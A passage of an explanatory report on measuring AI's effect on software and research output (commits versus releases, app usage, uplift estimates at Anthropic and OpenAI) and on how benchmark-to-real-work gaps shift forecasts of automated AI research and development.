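| Pull requests | +11% | +65% | +72% | 150% |
| Projects worked on | +14% | +26% | +14% | 50% |
| Releases | +10% | +20% | not measured | 30% |

The study's headline comparison, 180% more commits but 30% more releases, comes from the last column. Demirer and colleagues calculated these totals by adding the effect on people who adopted autocomplete in 2022 to the effects on people who adopted agents in 2025, so no single group of developers experienced them. Autonomous agents cannot publish releases, so they raise only the commit figure. Without them, the increases are 145% for commits and 30% for releases, which is still a large drop.

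The percentages are also averages of individual developers' gains, so they can exceed the growth in total output. If one developer goes from 1 commit a week to 2 and another from 100 to 110, the average gain is 55%, but total commits rise by 11%. AI helped the least active developers most. With interactive agents, commits rose by 217% among the least active quarter of developers and by 62% among the most active.

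Demirer and colleagues matched each adopter with a similar developer who was active on the same date one year earlier, because developers in the same year might have been using AI without leaving public traces, which would have hidden part of the effect. However, anything else that changed between the two years may be counted as an effect of AI. People may also adopt a tool just as they start a busy period. To test for this, Demirer and colleagues applied the method to Docker, a software-packaging tool unrelated to AI, and found a lasting 23% rise in commits. Even if that whole rise were bias, most of the 109% rise for interactive agents would remain.

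Newer tools narrowed the gap at some stages, but not clearly at the last one, releases. The rise in pull requests was about 30% as large as the rise in commits with autocomplete, and 60% as large with interactive agents. For releases, the figures were 28% and 19%, but the effect of autocomplete on releases (10%, with a standard error of 4 points) is too uncertain to show that the gap widened. The result for releases is also based on fewer developers, because the method requires developers who had published something shortly before adopting the tool.

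Delay may explain part of the shortfall. The effect on releases grew gradually over the 30 weeks, and a project can take months to turn new code into a new version. Some evidence suggests that better models also matter. Among people who adopted Claude Code in its first three weeks, the effect on commits was stable under Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 and rose sharply after Opus 4.5 came out. Autocomplete users in 2022, whose model did not change, had no such rise. This comparison covers only commits, so it doesn't show whether the extra work reached users.

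### Why extra code produces few extra releases

Demirer and colleagues explain the pattern with a model in which every stage combines the output of the stage before with human effort. Extra code is worth little if nobody has more time to assemble, check and publish it. If G is the factor by which output has grown at one stage, the factor at the next stage is

(0.75 · G^(−3) + 0.25)^(−1/3)

They chose the weight of 0.75 and the exponent to fit the autocomplete data. The exponent corresponds to an elasticity of substitution of 0.25, so extra code can hardly replace human effort.

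Autocomplete multiplied lines of code by 3.28. From that, the formula gives a factor of 1.54 for files (1.51 measured). Applying the formula to each result in turn gives 1.30 for commits (1.36 measured), 1.19 for pull requests (1.11), 1.13 for projects (1.14) and 1.09 for releases (1.10). The match is close, but it is a modest test of the model because two numbers in the formula were chosen to fit these five measurements.

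The fitted formula implies that even an unlimited supply of code would raise releases by only about 9%, and autocomplete had already achieved almost all of that increase. Interactive agents raised releases by 20%, so under this model they must also help with later stages, such as preparing commits and pull requests. Better code writing alone would not narrow the gap further, but future tools could do so by taking over review and publishing, which Demirer and colleagues consider possible.

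### More apps without more use

The last stage is people using the software. Demirer and colleagues counted new apps in four marketplaces and the ratings or downloads each received in its first three months. New apps for Apple's devices rose from between 30,000 and 50,000 a month in 2023 and 2024 to about 100,000 in April 2026. New extensions for the Chrome browser more than doubled from 2023 to 2026. Releases on Google's store partly recovered after a long decline. Releases did not accelerate on SourceForge, an older site for desktop software.

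Total use of each month's new apps did not rise in any of these marketplaces. On Apple's store, the share of new apps with fewer than ten ratings after three months rose from about 79% to 86%. Demirer and colleagues conclude that most of the additional apps are not reaching users.

The number of apps that find an audience may still be growing, even though the share that do not is rising. If the number of new apps doubled while the share with at least ten ratings fell from 21% to 14%, the number with at least ten ratings would rise by a third. Low use also has two possible causes, which are indistinguishable in these data. The new apps may be poor, perhaps because AI is worse at working out what people want than at writing code. Or people may have no more time for apps than before and no good way to find new ones, in which case total use would stay flat even if AI made excellent software.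 Ratings and downloads also exclude software that companies build for their own use.

### Work that nobody would have done by hand

Some studies estimate how long a person would have needed to produce the same output without AI. These estimates overstate the gain from AI because it changes what people choose to build, an effect economists call task substitution.

Suppose an engineer fixes two bugs in an eight-hour day without AI. With AI, the same fixes take seven hours, and the engineer uses the remaining hour to build a dashboard that would have taken 24 hours by hand. Doing all of this by hand would take 8 + 24 = 32 hours, but a fourfold productivity uplift is too high an estimate because nobody would have spent 24 hours on that dashboard. If the dashboard is worth two hours of the engineer's time, the day's work is worth ten hours and the uplift is 10/8, or 1.25. Counting only the bug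 fixes gives 8/7, or 1.14, which is too low because the dashboard has some value.

Kwa says people at METR now produce a good deal of code that they would not have written by hand. Examples include diagramming how all the tasks in a project depend on each other and redoing a project's entire statistical method for a single sanity check.

Epoch AI tried to measure replacement time at OpenAI using the public repository for Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. It asked three language models how long an experienced engineer would need to reproduce each merged pull request without AI. It then added up the estimated hours for each of 41 core contributors on each day they committed code.

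| Quarter | Contributor-days | At least 12 hours of work | At least 24 hours of work |
|---|---|---|---|
| April–June 2025 | 101 | 14.9% | 2.0% |
| July–September 2025 | 422 | 7.1% | 0.7% |
| October–December 2025 | 578 | 7.3% | 1.0% |
| January–March 2026 | 913 | 18.0% | 5.1% |
| April–June 2026 | 844 | 25.1% | 8.2% |

Nobody can do 24 hours of unaided work in a day, so the last column is a sign that something changed in early 2026. The starting figure is weak because it rests on only two days (2.0% of 101). The share rose about twelvefold from the following quarter to the end.

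Such a rise at the extreme end can come from a much smaller change in the typical day. If daily hours follow a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, the two percentages for July–September 2025 imply a median of about 4.3 hours of work. Those for April–June 2026 imply 6.3 hours, 1.5 times as much. The distribution also widened, with more very productive days.

The level of the estimates is less certain than their trend. The three models ranked the pull requests in almost the same order, but for the typical request the highest estimate was 2.5 times the lowest, and Epoch AI has no actual times to check them against. Task substitution could also have grown over the year, since more low-value projects are worth starting when code takes less work to write. Epoch AI therefore treats the figures only as an upper limit on the time saved.

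### Eight times as much code at Anthropic

Anthropic reports that, by its own count, its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. Kwa estimates the researcher uplift implied by this increase, which he defines as how much faster all of a researcher's activities would have to go to produce the same benefit.

He starts with a Cobb-Douglas function, a standard formula in economics for output that needs more than one input. If a researcher spends a share β of the time on coding before AI, and AI multiplies code output by M while other work stays the same, then

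uplift = M^β

For a researcher who used to spend half the day coding, this gives 8^0.5 = 2.83. The square root reflects diminishing returns, since eight times as much code with the same amount of thinking, planning and writing is worth much less than eight times as much of everything.

This calculation depends on several assumptions:

- A line of code is worth as much as before, and AI needs no more lines than people do for the same function.
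- Coding used to take half of a researcher's time.
- AI does not help with anything except code.
- Researchers divide their time in the way that most advances the research.
- The mix of people who contribute code has not changed in a way that distorts the average.

Kwa regards the third assumption as cautious, because AI probably does help with other work. The uplift depends heavily on the second assumption, the share of time spent on coding. If that share were only a third, the uplift would be exactly 2, and if it were 30%, the uplift would be 1.9. Kwa based the share on what people he asked found reasonable, and he says that a more thorough analysis should vary it.

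The result depends much less on how easily extra code can replace other work. If extra code is a poor substitute, researchers will spend less of their time coding, so they can produce eight times as much code only if AI makes coding extremely fast. In Kwa's example with an elasticity of 0.5, coding has to be 23 times as fast, and its share of the working day falls from 50% to 17%. The time this frees for other work keeps the uplift at 2.75.

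The table shows how other changes affect the estimate. The figures for coding time and for Rush's example apply the simple formula above.

| Assumption | Researcher uplift |
|---|---|
| Kwa's basic case | 2.83 |
| Coding took a third of the time | 2.0 |
| AI speeds up unimportant code much more than important code | 2.33–2.66 |
| The same, and AI-written code is 1.83 times as long | 1.84–2.08 |
| Only 2.5 times as much real code (Rush's example) | 1.6 |

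The factor of 1.83 comes from METR's early-2025 experiment, in which developers wrote more lines when they could use AI. The estimate is very uncertain (the interval is 1.22 to 2.57), and the models have changed since. Kwa doubts that longer code explains most of the increase at Anthropic. Output per person rose from 2.5 times the old level in late 2025 to 5.8 times in early 2026 and 8 times in the next quarter, but AI was already writing most of the code at the start of that period, and he does not think the newer models write much wordier code.

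Kwa's central estimate is about 2.5. Nate Rush, a colleague at METR, accepts that an uplift of 2 is plausible but thinks Kwa draws too much from a single measure. If AI code is 1.5 times as long and about half of it has very little value, he argues, the amount of real code has risen only about 2.5-fold and the argument no longer holds. He is also more worried about who counts as a contributor, because Anthropic includes everyone who has written code in the past twelve months, and many of them may not do research.

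If Kwa's basic formula is right, uplift rose from 1.6 to 2.4 and then to 2.8 over those three quarters. That would mean uplift responds quickly to new models and shows no sign yet of a ceiling. But these estimates would also rise if people were writing more and more code of little value, which is likely to some extent because of task substitution.

### Faster researchers and faster research

Anthropic's assessment of its overall progress was much more modest. Its April 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview described the acceleration from AI as "well short of" a sustained doubling, and said the gain was mostly in carrying out engineering work, not in research judgement. Anthropic has not published its method, so outsiders cannot check this finding any better than the company's larger numbers.

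The two estimates can both be right, because progress in AI also depends on computing power. Kwa uses a rough formula from Greenblatt in which the pace of research grows as researcher uplift to the power of 0.55. An uplift of 2.83 then makes research only 1.77 times as fast, and doubling the pace requires an uplift of about 3.5. The same steps applied to the code figures for early 2026, just before Anthropic published its assessment, give an uplift of 2.4 and research 1.6 times as fast. The delay again comes from a queue, here the wait for experiments to finish, rather than from a failure of the AI.

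Anthropic also publishes an index of how much of its AI research and development Claude "leads". This share, which is also self-reported, rose from under 1% in February 2026 to 26% in August. That does not mean Claude's ability rose 26-fold. As with the change that had to meet eight requirements, a steady improvement can look sudden. If leading a piece of work takes ten correct steps, raising the success rate on each step from 60% to 87.5% raises the share from 0.6% to 26%.

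The index is good evidence that Anthropic's use of Claude changed quickly, but it can't be used to calculate a lag because no benchmark scores exist for the same work. It doesn't measure research speed either. Even if people spent no time on the 26%, the remaining 74% would limit the speedup to a factor of 1.35.

### Research tasks at OpenAI

OpenAI's internal data are closer to a test of the two models, because they group real research tasks by length. In Naam's reading, the 80% horizon stayed at about 15 minutes from January to July 2026. If he is right, the lag at 80% reliability grew by a month every month, as it would under a ceiling.

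OpenAI's published success rates give a different impression. Agents completed 23% of two-to-four-hour tasks on their own in March and 46% in October. These figures don't refute Naam, because the two measures cover different parts of the success curve. An AI can get much better at long tasks while still failing one in five short ones.

METR's success curve shows how both could be true. The table assumes that every two-to-four-hour task took 170 minutes, roughly the middle of that range on a logarithmic scale, and that Naam's figure of 15 minutes is correct for March.

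| Case | 80% horizon | Slope | 50% horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| March | 15 minutes | 1.07 | 55 minutes |
| October, if the 80% horizon did not change | 15 minutes | 0.64 | 2 hours 12 minutes |
| October, if the slope did not change | 40 minutes | 1.07 | 2 hours 26 minutes |

In both October cases, the 50% horizon has grown by a factor of about 2.5 in seven months, doubling every 5 to 5.5 months. That is slower than a benchmark that doubles every 4 months, so the lag would grow by two or three months a year. For jobs that need 80% reliability, the outcome depends on which case is right. If the slope fell, developers who need dependable help with short tasks gained nothing over those seven months.

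The dates are also consistent with both readings. Naam's period ends in July and OpenAI's in October, so much of the improvement could have come in the three months after Naam's ends. A flat trend over half a year is weak evidence of a permanent ceiling, especially if a new model came out soon afterwards.

All of these success rates come from OpenAI, whose staff chose which tasks to give the agents. As the agents improved, staff may have given them harder work of the same length, which would hide progress. The mix of tasks may also have changed. Agents do far better at monitoring training runs than at writing the code that serves models to users, so more monitoring would raise the overall rate even if the AI had not improved. Some failures on short tasks may come from missing permissions or information that a colleague could have obtained. To separate these from real weaknesses, OpenAI would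 have to rerun a fixed set of past tasks with each new model and record why each attempt failed.

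## How each model changes forecasts of automated research

OpenAI's internal tasks take people hours, but forecasts of automated research concern work that takes months or years. A small difference in growth therefore has much longer to build up.

Suppose the benchmark horizon is 16 hours, about the most that METR's suite could measure reliably in May 2026, and doubles every 4 months. To reach 167 hours, a working month, it needs log2(167/16) = 3.4 doublings, or about 14 months. A real-work horizon that starts a third as long and doubles equally fast gets there in 20 months. If it doubles every 7 months instead, it takes 35 months.

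| Target | Benchmark horizon | Real work, constant gap factor of 3 | Real work, gap factor of 3 at the start, doubling every 7 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 167 hours (a working month) | 14 months | 20 months | 35 months |
| 2,000 hours (a working year) | 28 months | 34 months | 60 months |
| 20,000 hours (ten working years) | 41 months | 47 months | 83 months |

A constant lag adds 4 · log2(3) = 6.3 months to the forecast date, whatever the target. Slower growth in the real-work horizon adds 21 months for a target of one working month, 32 for one working year and 42 for ten working years, because each doubling takes three months longer than on the benchmark. If the real-work horizon has a ceiling below the target, it never reaches the target.

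It is also unclear what time horizon forecasts should use as the target. METR (2026) warns against speculating about the effects of horizons of months or years. Its tasks are self-contained, whereas most months-long projects require collaboration. An AI with a three-year horizon might be able to replace someone on a three-year project who gets regular feedback from a manager, or it might be able to do the whole project alone. METR's results can't show which, because none of its tasks involves several rounds of exchange with a person.

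### Seven gaps after a benchmark

In April 2025, AI 2027 accounted for the gap by listing what a benchmark leaves out and assigning each item a number of months. In it, Eli Lifland and Nikola Jurkovic worked with FutureSearch, a forecasting group, to predict when a "superhuman coder" would arrive. An AI company could use 5% of its computing budget to run 30 times as many of these agents as it has research engineers, and each agent would do the coding for AI research 30 times as fast as the company's best engineer.

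The "benchmarks-and-gaps" method starts from RE-Bench, which it counts as saturated when AI averages 1.5 on five of the tasks, roughly what the best human could score with eight hours for each. AI then has to cross seven gaps in order, because each milestone includes the earlier ones. The table gives median estimates, in months of progress at the 2024 pace.

| Gap | What AI must be able to do | Lifland | Jurkovic | FutureSearch |
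|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time horizon | Month-long projects with clear instructions and tests, at 80% reliability | 18 | 16 | 12.7 |
| Engineering complexity | Change over 20,000 lines in files totalling over 500,000 | 3 | 3 | 11 |
| Feedback loops | Work from a vague description, without tests | 6 | 3 | 18.3 |
| Parallel projects | Handle several codebases that depend on each other | 1.4 | 1.2 | 2 |
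| Specialisation | Work on AI companies' actual projects | 1.7 | 0.4 | 2.4 |
| Cost and speed | Run 30 times as many agents, 30 times as fast | 6.9 | 6 | 13.5 |
| Other gaps | Whatever the list has missed | 5.5 | 3 | 14.7 |
| Simple total | | 42.5 | 32.6 | 74.6 |

The model's forecasts differ from the simple totals for two reasons. The estimates are skewed towards long delays, so the median total is longer than the sum of the medians. But in the simulation, better AI speeds up AI research, so the later work takes less time. The resulting median forecasts were 2028 for Lifland, 2027 for Jurkovic and 2032 for FutureSearch.

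The first row mostly covers further progress on benchmark-like tasks. The other six rows add up to 24.5 months for Lifland, 16.6 for Jurkovic and 61.9 for FutureSearch. These rows describe a constant lag, since each gap takes a certain amount of progress to cross and does not return afterwards. Only the width of the ranges reflects a persistent gap. Lifland's 80% range for feedback loops, for example, runs from 0.8 to 45 months.

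The feedback row is the most relevant to the dispute about easy-to-verify tasks. On RE-Bench, an AI can check its score at any time, and researchers can run it repeatedly and keep the best attempt. Jurkovic estimated that keeping the best attempt was equivalent to four to eight months of progress and accounted for about a third of the feedback gap, so the whole gap would be 12 to 24 months. He expected AI that could already handle very long projects to have crossed half of it, leaving 6 to 12 months. His final median was lower, at 3 months, with a range of 0.5 to 18 months. He lowered the bottom of the range because he thought that training on easily graded tasks might carry over well to other work.

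Jurkovic also estimated the lag between models reaching a given success rate on METR's tidier tasks and reaching it on the messier ones. On tasks under an hour, Claude 3.7 Sonnet succeeded about 60% of the time on the messier ones in February 2025. A version of GPT-4 had passed that rate on the tidier ones in November 2023, 15 months earlier. On longer tasks, the same comparison with o1 and GPT-4o gave a lag of 7 months. Each figure comes from a single pair of models, so neither shows whether the lag was growing.

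### Why FutureSearch expected longer delays

Dan Schwarz of FutureSearch calls feedback the biggest point of disagreement. If a software task takes a person six months, and researchers need that long to produce training examples or check the results, he finds it hard to imagine developing an AI for the task in much less than six months.

This argument implies slower growth rather than a fixed delay. If examples of two-month tasks take two months to produce and examples of two-year tasks take two years, each doubling of the horizon could take longer than the last. Companies could start on the long examples early and produce many at once, but they would still have to wait for the first ones to finish. The argument is weaker if AI can learn long tasks from shorter ones. Lifland thought this likely, noting that a long project contains many smaller tasks that probably use similar skills. But he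 admitted that progress on easy-to-evaluate benchmarks had repeatedly surprised him, while the real-world impact was smaller than he would have expected.

FutureSearch disagreed with the other forecasters on three more rows. Lifland and Jurkovic treated a larger codebase as another kind of longer task, and assumed that the amount of code an AI can handle doubles at a steady rate. FutureSearch thought that making a 20,000-line change to a 500,000-line codebase was a different kind of problem and might require specially made training data. It also expected the price of running AI to fall about tenfold a year, while the others relied on an estimate of about fiftyfold. It thought the most likely gap missing from the list was communication between agents, which have to divide up tasks and combine their work.

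### Objections to the list

AI 2027 published a curve fitted to RE-Bench scores, which reached saturation in 2026. An outside critic, a computational physicist, read the simulation's code and found that it did not use this curve directly. It used the forecasters' own ranges for the saturation date, and Lifland's ran from September 2025 to January 2031. The curve also depended on a guess that scores would level off at about 2. Without that guess, the best fit implied that scores had already almost stopped rising. The critic added that nobody can check estimates of how long it will take to improve a technology that does not exist yet.

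Lifland and Kokotajlo replied that forecasters should adjust a fitted curve when they have other evidence. They argued that a curve levelling off at 0.5 made no sense because reference solutions to the RE-Bench tasks already scored 1.0. They agreed that the method might be better without RE-Bench, and paid the critic $500 for finding mistakes. They still thought theirs was the least bad model available and challenged others to do better.

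A reader on LessWrong objected to listing the gaps at all, arguing that people are bad at guessing which abilities a job requires and tend to discover new gaps once AI has crossed the known ones. The reader added that the list left out the ability to come up with new ideas. One of the forecasters replied that a superhuman coder hardly needs that ability. He also thought it had generally been clearer with earlier benchmarks that solving them would not be nearly enough, though he conceded that people had once thought solving chess would be.

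The "other gaps" row makes only a one-time allowance for surprises. If AI crosses a six-month gap every six months, but people discover another gap of the same size each time, the estimated time remaining never falls, even though AI keeps improving. Seeing this pattern requires comparing estimates made at different times.

When Lifland revised the model in May 2025, his median under this method moved from December 2028 to March 2030. The largest change, which added eight months, was a better treatment of diminishing returns to software research, not a wider gap.

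### How long a horizon is enough?

Forecasters can also account for the gap by raising the benchmark horizon they require. AI 2027's simpler method extends METR's trend to the horizon that a superhuman coder would need. Lifland thought a six-month horizon would be enough on real work, measured by how long the best people would take with strong incentives. On tasks like METR's, he thought the same AI would need a ten-year horizon. That is a gap factor of 20, though part of it adjusts for how METR times people.

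If the horizon doubles every 4.5 months, which was the forecast's central estimate, a factor of 20 adds 19 months. But Lifland gave a 45% chance to superexponential growth, in which each doubling takes less time than the one before. The model made each doubling 10% shorter, so n doublings take

45 · (1 − 0.9^n) months

If the 80% horizon starts at Claude 3.7 Sonnet's 15 minutes and grows superexponentially, it reaches six working months after about 32 months and ten working years after about 37. The factor of 20 between those two horizons adds less than five months. Even a large constant gap factor therefore delays automated research only slightly, provided that the real-work horizon accelerates along with the benchmark horizon.

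The outside critic noted that this curve becomes infinite after 45 months whatever the starting horizon, even a nanosecond. The critic also fitted two accelerating curves to METR's data, and both fit about equally well. By 2030, one becomes infinite while the other gives a horizon of a few months. Lifland and Kokotajlo found the slower curve less plausible, arguing that acceleration is more likely at long horizons because going from 100 years to 1,000 is probably much easier than going from 1 day to 10.

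In December 2025, the AI Futures Project, the group behind AI 2027, published the *AI Futures Model*. It predicts when an Automated Coder will arrive, defined as AI that a company would rather keep for coding than its human software engineers. The new model still extends METR's trend to the horizon that this milestone seems to require, and it adjusts for changes in computing power, staff and AI's own contribution to research.

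Kokotajlo was unsure which horizon to choose: "is a 1 month 80% horizon enough? Or do we need 100 years?" One month and 100 years are about ten doublings apart, which would take about 41 months if the horizon doubles every 4 months.

A range this wide is to be expected from a forecaster who doesn't know whether the gap is growing. In the opening example, suppose the job requires a real-work horizon of 2,000 hours. If the gap factor stays at 3, the benchmark horizon is three working years when the real-work horizon reaches that target. If the real-work horizon grows more slowly, it takes 60 months to reach the target, and by then the benchmark horizon is about 256 working years. A forecaster can therefore represent a constant gap factor with a single required benchmark horizon, but under slower growth the required benchmark horizon depends on how long the real-work horizon takes to reach its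 target.

Forecasts depend on how much easier or harder each doubling becomes, as well as on the required horizon. According to METR, changing this setting alone can move the forecast date for the Automated Coder from 2028 to 2050. When Kokotajlo replaced superexponential growth with a steady exponential, his date moved five years later, to 2034. When he also assumed that the recent 4-month doubling time would continue, his date was 2030.

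With Lifland's median settings, the new model put a superhuman coder in December 2031, up to five years later than the old one. About two of those five years came from assuming that AI speeds up research less before it can do all the coding. The gap between benchmarks and usefulness also affects the forecast this way, because less useful AI does less to speed up the development of its successors. Lifland then moved his own median from late 2030 to mid-2032, mainly to allow for unknown mistakes in the model and for shortages of training data.

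### A model without time horizons

Kwa thought the AI Futures Model was far too sensitive to time horizons. His model in METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) leaves out time horizons and uses 8 parameters instead of 33. METR describes it as one researcher's simplified version of the AI Futures Model.

Kwa's model follows f, the share of AI research and development tasks that AI can do. This share depends on effective compute, which is computing power C multiplied by the efficiency S of the software that uses it:

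ln(f / (1 − f)) = v · ln(C · S / E)

E is the effective compute at which AI can do half the tasks. The number v, which Kwa calls automation velocity, sets how quickly further progress turns into automation.

In this formula, a constant lag corresponds to a larger E, which delays every level of automation by the same amount of time if effective compute grows steadily. Slower growth corresponds to a lower v, which makes each further step take longer. The formula cannot represent a ceiling on automation, because f always approaches 100%.

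Kwa assumed that AI could do between 25% and 50% of the tasks in January 2026, so what happens next depends largely on v, which measures how quickly that share rises as effective compute grows. He guessed that effective compute would have to grow 4.5- to 67-fold for the share to rise from 50% to 73%. Software efficiency was growing 5-fold a year and computing power 2.6-fold, so effective compute was growing 13-fold a year. At that pace, going from 50% to 73% would take 7 to 20 months, and going from 50% to 99% would take 32 to 90 months.

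In the full model, the pace changes because automation speeds up software research. The rate at which software efficiency improves is

S′ = (L / (1 − f))^α · C^ζ · S^(1 − β)

where L is the amount of human labour, and α and ζ set how much extra labour and extra computing power help. A higher β means that improvements get harder to find more quickly. People work only on the tasks that AI cannot do. When AI can do half of them, each remaining task therefore gets twice as much human labour, and at 99% it gets 100 times as much.

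Kwa's model gives a median date of 2032 for 99% automation. Its most influential assumptions are v and β. Setting β at 0.9, close to the top of its range, delays the median only to 2034, and lowering v delays it beyond 2036 only if v is near the slow end of his range. He concludes that any reasonable model will predict superhuman AI researchers before 2036, unless progress stalls or people deliberately slow it down.

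That conclusion is stronger than the inputs justify. Kwa spent about 15 hours on the model, calls its parameter values educated guesses, and doubts that anyone can test it on earlier years, when AI did little of the work. The model also leaves out the possibility that AI levels off at, say, 80% of the tasks, in which case automation could never increase human labour on the remaining tasks more than fivefold.

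Kwa suggests estimating v from data by repeating uplift studies over several years, or by using time horizons with a correction for the difference between benchmarks and real work. So forecasters who leave out time horizons still need to know how the gap changes. One reader doubted that uplift studies would give much more precise estimates than time horizons.

### Extrapolating uplift instead

In December 2025, Kokotajlo said he would rather extrapolate coding uplift than time horizons if the data existed. In August 2026, the AI Futures Project added uplift and AI companies' revenue to its model as alternatives to time horizons, and gave uplift the most weight. With uplift, it is easier to say what speedup would amount to an Automated Coder than what time horizon would, and the forecast depends less on whether growth is superexponential.

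The simplest version assumes that uplift minus 1, the gain over working without AI, doubles at a steady rate. If uplift is U0 today, the gain doubles every d months and the Automated Coder requires an uplift of U1, the time remaining is

d · log2((U1 − 1) / (U0 − 1))

Kokotajlo's median values were a current uplift of 2, a doubling time of 5 months and a target uplift of 20. The gain, which is the uplift minus 1, has to rise from 1 to 19. That takes 4.25 doublings, or about 21 months. With these values and a start date of August 2026, the Automated Coder arrives around May 2028.

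In the table, each row after the first changes one of his values.

| Assumption | Months to the Automated Coder |
|---|---|
| Kokotajlo's values | 21 |
| Uplift is 4 today | 13 |
| Uplift is 1.5 today | 26 |
| Uplift is 1.04 today | 44 |
| The gain doubles every 3.5 months | 15 |
| The gain doubles every 10 months | 42 |
| The target is 10 | 16 |
| The target is 32 | 25 |

The choice of target uplift affects the forecast least. Setting it to 32, the full model's median for this milestone, adds less than four months. Setting today's uplift to 1.04 doubles the wait. That figure is the result for new developers in METR's late-2025 experiment, and Kokotajlo treated it as something like a lower bound.

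The doubling time is harder to justify because it relies on surveys of Anthropic's staff. A rise in uplift from 1.25 to 4 in seven months implies that the gain doubled about every 2 months. Claude Mythos Preview was above the long-term trend in capability, and correcting for that gives a doubling time of 3.5 months. Kokotajlo chose 5 months because Lifland and Greenblatt, whose judgement he respects, thought growth was slower.

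Uplift measures real work, so a forecast based on it no longer needs an estimate of the current gap between benchmarks and usefulness. The remaining assumption is that the gain will keep doubling until uplift reaches 20, when coding takes 5% of the time it would take by hand. With Kokotajlo's values, that share falls from 50% today to 33% after 5 months, 20% after 10, 11% after 15 and 6% after 20.

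If people must still do a tenth of the coding work by hand, uplift can never exceed 10 and the Automated Coder does not arrive. That limit would contradict Kokotajlo's forecast only from about month 16, but growth could slow sooner. In the earlier example of a one-hour job, each doubling of the real-work horizon multiplies the gain by less than the previous doubling did, because describing and checking the work takes just as long. For the gain to keep doubling, developers have to hand over longer jobs or spend less time describing and checking each one.

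The full AI Futures Model rules out such a limit by assumption. The share of coding tasks that AI can do follows an S-shaped curve that would level off above 100% (at 105% by default), so it eventually passes 100%. If the curve levelled off at exactly 100%, people would always do some important coding tasks better than AI, which the forecasters consider unrealistic. Kwa calls the default of 105% somewhat arbitrary.

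Brendan Halstead, who works on the model with Kokotajlo and Lifland, said the trend could slow if AI's ability to reason soundly and do what people intend improves more slowly than its technical skill. If useful work needs both, uplift will grow more slowly once technical skill is no longer the main limit. With Halstead's settings, the model gave a 70% chance of an Automated Coder by January 2030 and nearly 90% by January 2035. He found this too confident and lowered his own estimates to 60% and 80%.

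Kokotajlo chose his settings without calculating the results, and was struck that uplift, revenue and time horizons gave him nearly the same date. This agreement is weaker evidence than three separate measurements would be, because he chose all the settings and the forecasters acknowledge that they may have been subconsciously biased towards their existing views.

A comparison with AI 2027's scenario gave a similar date. The forecasters judged that AI overall was progressing at 70–90% of the scenario's pace. At 75%, the Automated Coder would arrive in mid-2027, and at 60%, in early 2028. But uplift had progressed much more slowly relative to the scenario than their other measures had. They attribute part of this shortfall to overestimating uplift at the scenario's starting date. Any remaining shortfall would fit the view that usefulness was falling behind other signs of progress.

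### From automated coding to automated research

An Automated Coder would not automate AI research. Someone would still have to choose which experiments to run and learn from the results, and experiments would still need computing power. Research could therefore speed up much less than coding. Under Kwa's and Greenblatt's rough formulas from the evidence on AI companies, if coding used to take half of a researcher's time and AI multiplies code output by 20, the researcher's uplift is 20^0.5 ≈ 4.5. Research then becomes 4.5^0.55 ≈ 2.3 times as fast.

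The AI Futures Project models research taste, meaning skill at choosing and interpreting experiments, separately from coding. Its next milestone after the Automated Coder is an AI with the taste of the best human researcher, which can automate all AI research and development. The time between these milestones depends on how good AI's taste is when coding is automated, how quickly it improves and how much a shortage of computing power slows experiments. Kwa's model does not separate taste from coding, so his date for 99% automation is not a date for the Automated Coder.

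Coding could therefore have a constant lag while research has a persistent gap. If research taste depends on experience with expensive experiments, AI may get much better at writing code for experiments without getting much better at deciding which experiments to run.

The forecasters found some evidence against this in 2026. In preliminary, unpublished tests by P-Zero Research, Claude Opus 5 matched expert humans on research taste. In response, Lifland raised by about a tenth his estimate of how fast AI's research taste improves. But the tests used tasks with verifiable answers, so they don't show how good AI's taste is when answers are hard to check.

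Progress after full automation also depends on taste. In the median case of the December 2025 model, each doubling of research speed that comes from better taste alone takes 20% longer than the one before. In 38% of the simulations, each doubling takes less time than the one before, and AI research can accelerate without more computing power. In August 2026, the forecasters began accounting for the time needed to train a new model before anyone can benefit from a better algorithm, which made very fast progress less likely in the forecast.

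In an April 2026 Redwood Research post, Greenblatt raised his probability of full AI R&D automation, not just automated coding, by the end of 2028 from about 15% to a bit below 30%. He calls these guesses unstable. He raised the estimate because several new models had exceeded his expectations and he had underestimated how well AI could do on very large, easy-to-verify software tasks. He also expected a large increase in training compute in 2026 and thought more useful AI would speed up progress.

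He still thought there was more than a 70% chance that it would take longer, partly because little of today's AI research is easy to check. AI can test an optimised version of a small experiment against a simple version known to be correct. It can also build well-specified internal tools, or try out prompts on a cheap benchmark. But checking whether a change improves a full-scale training run requires an expensive experiment. New training tasks for AI may also be hard to verify, because flaws in them are hard to spot.

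Greenblatt thinks AI would need taste at least as good as that of the best human experts to use expensive experiments more efficiently than they do, which he considered at least several years away at the current rate. His estimate for 2028 therefore depends partly on taste improving faster than it had so far, or on companies finding ways to rely less on it. In an extreme hypothetical, AI that did easy-to-verify tasks a trillion times faster and more cheaply than people would speed up research enormously even with no other improvement, because companies would find new ways to use it. Much smaller gains might also persuade companies to use more cheap, small-scale experiments, and the gap would then narrow partly because the work had changed.

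### Forecasts that assume full speed

Since August 2026, the AI Futures Project has made its forecasts conditional on AI development going as fast as is technically feasible. Its earlier documents implied that the forecasts allowed for deliberate slowdowns, but the forecasters had not thought much about this, and some had assumed there would be none. AI 2027 also excluded slowdowns by governments or AI companies.

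These dates therefore ignore pauses, and a calendar forecast has to add them. If companies stopped training new models for six months, Kokotajlo's 21 months could become 27 without any change in his view of the technology. The delay might be shorter than the pause, because developers could keep learning to use the models they already had. The more of the gap that comes from slow adoption rather than missing abilities, the shorter the delay would be.
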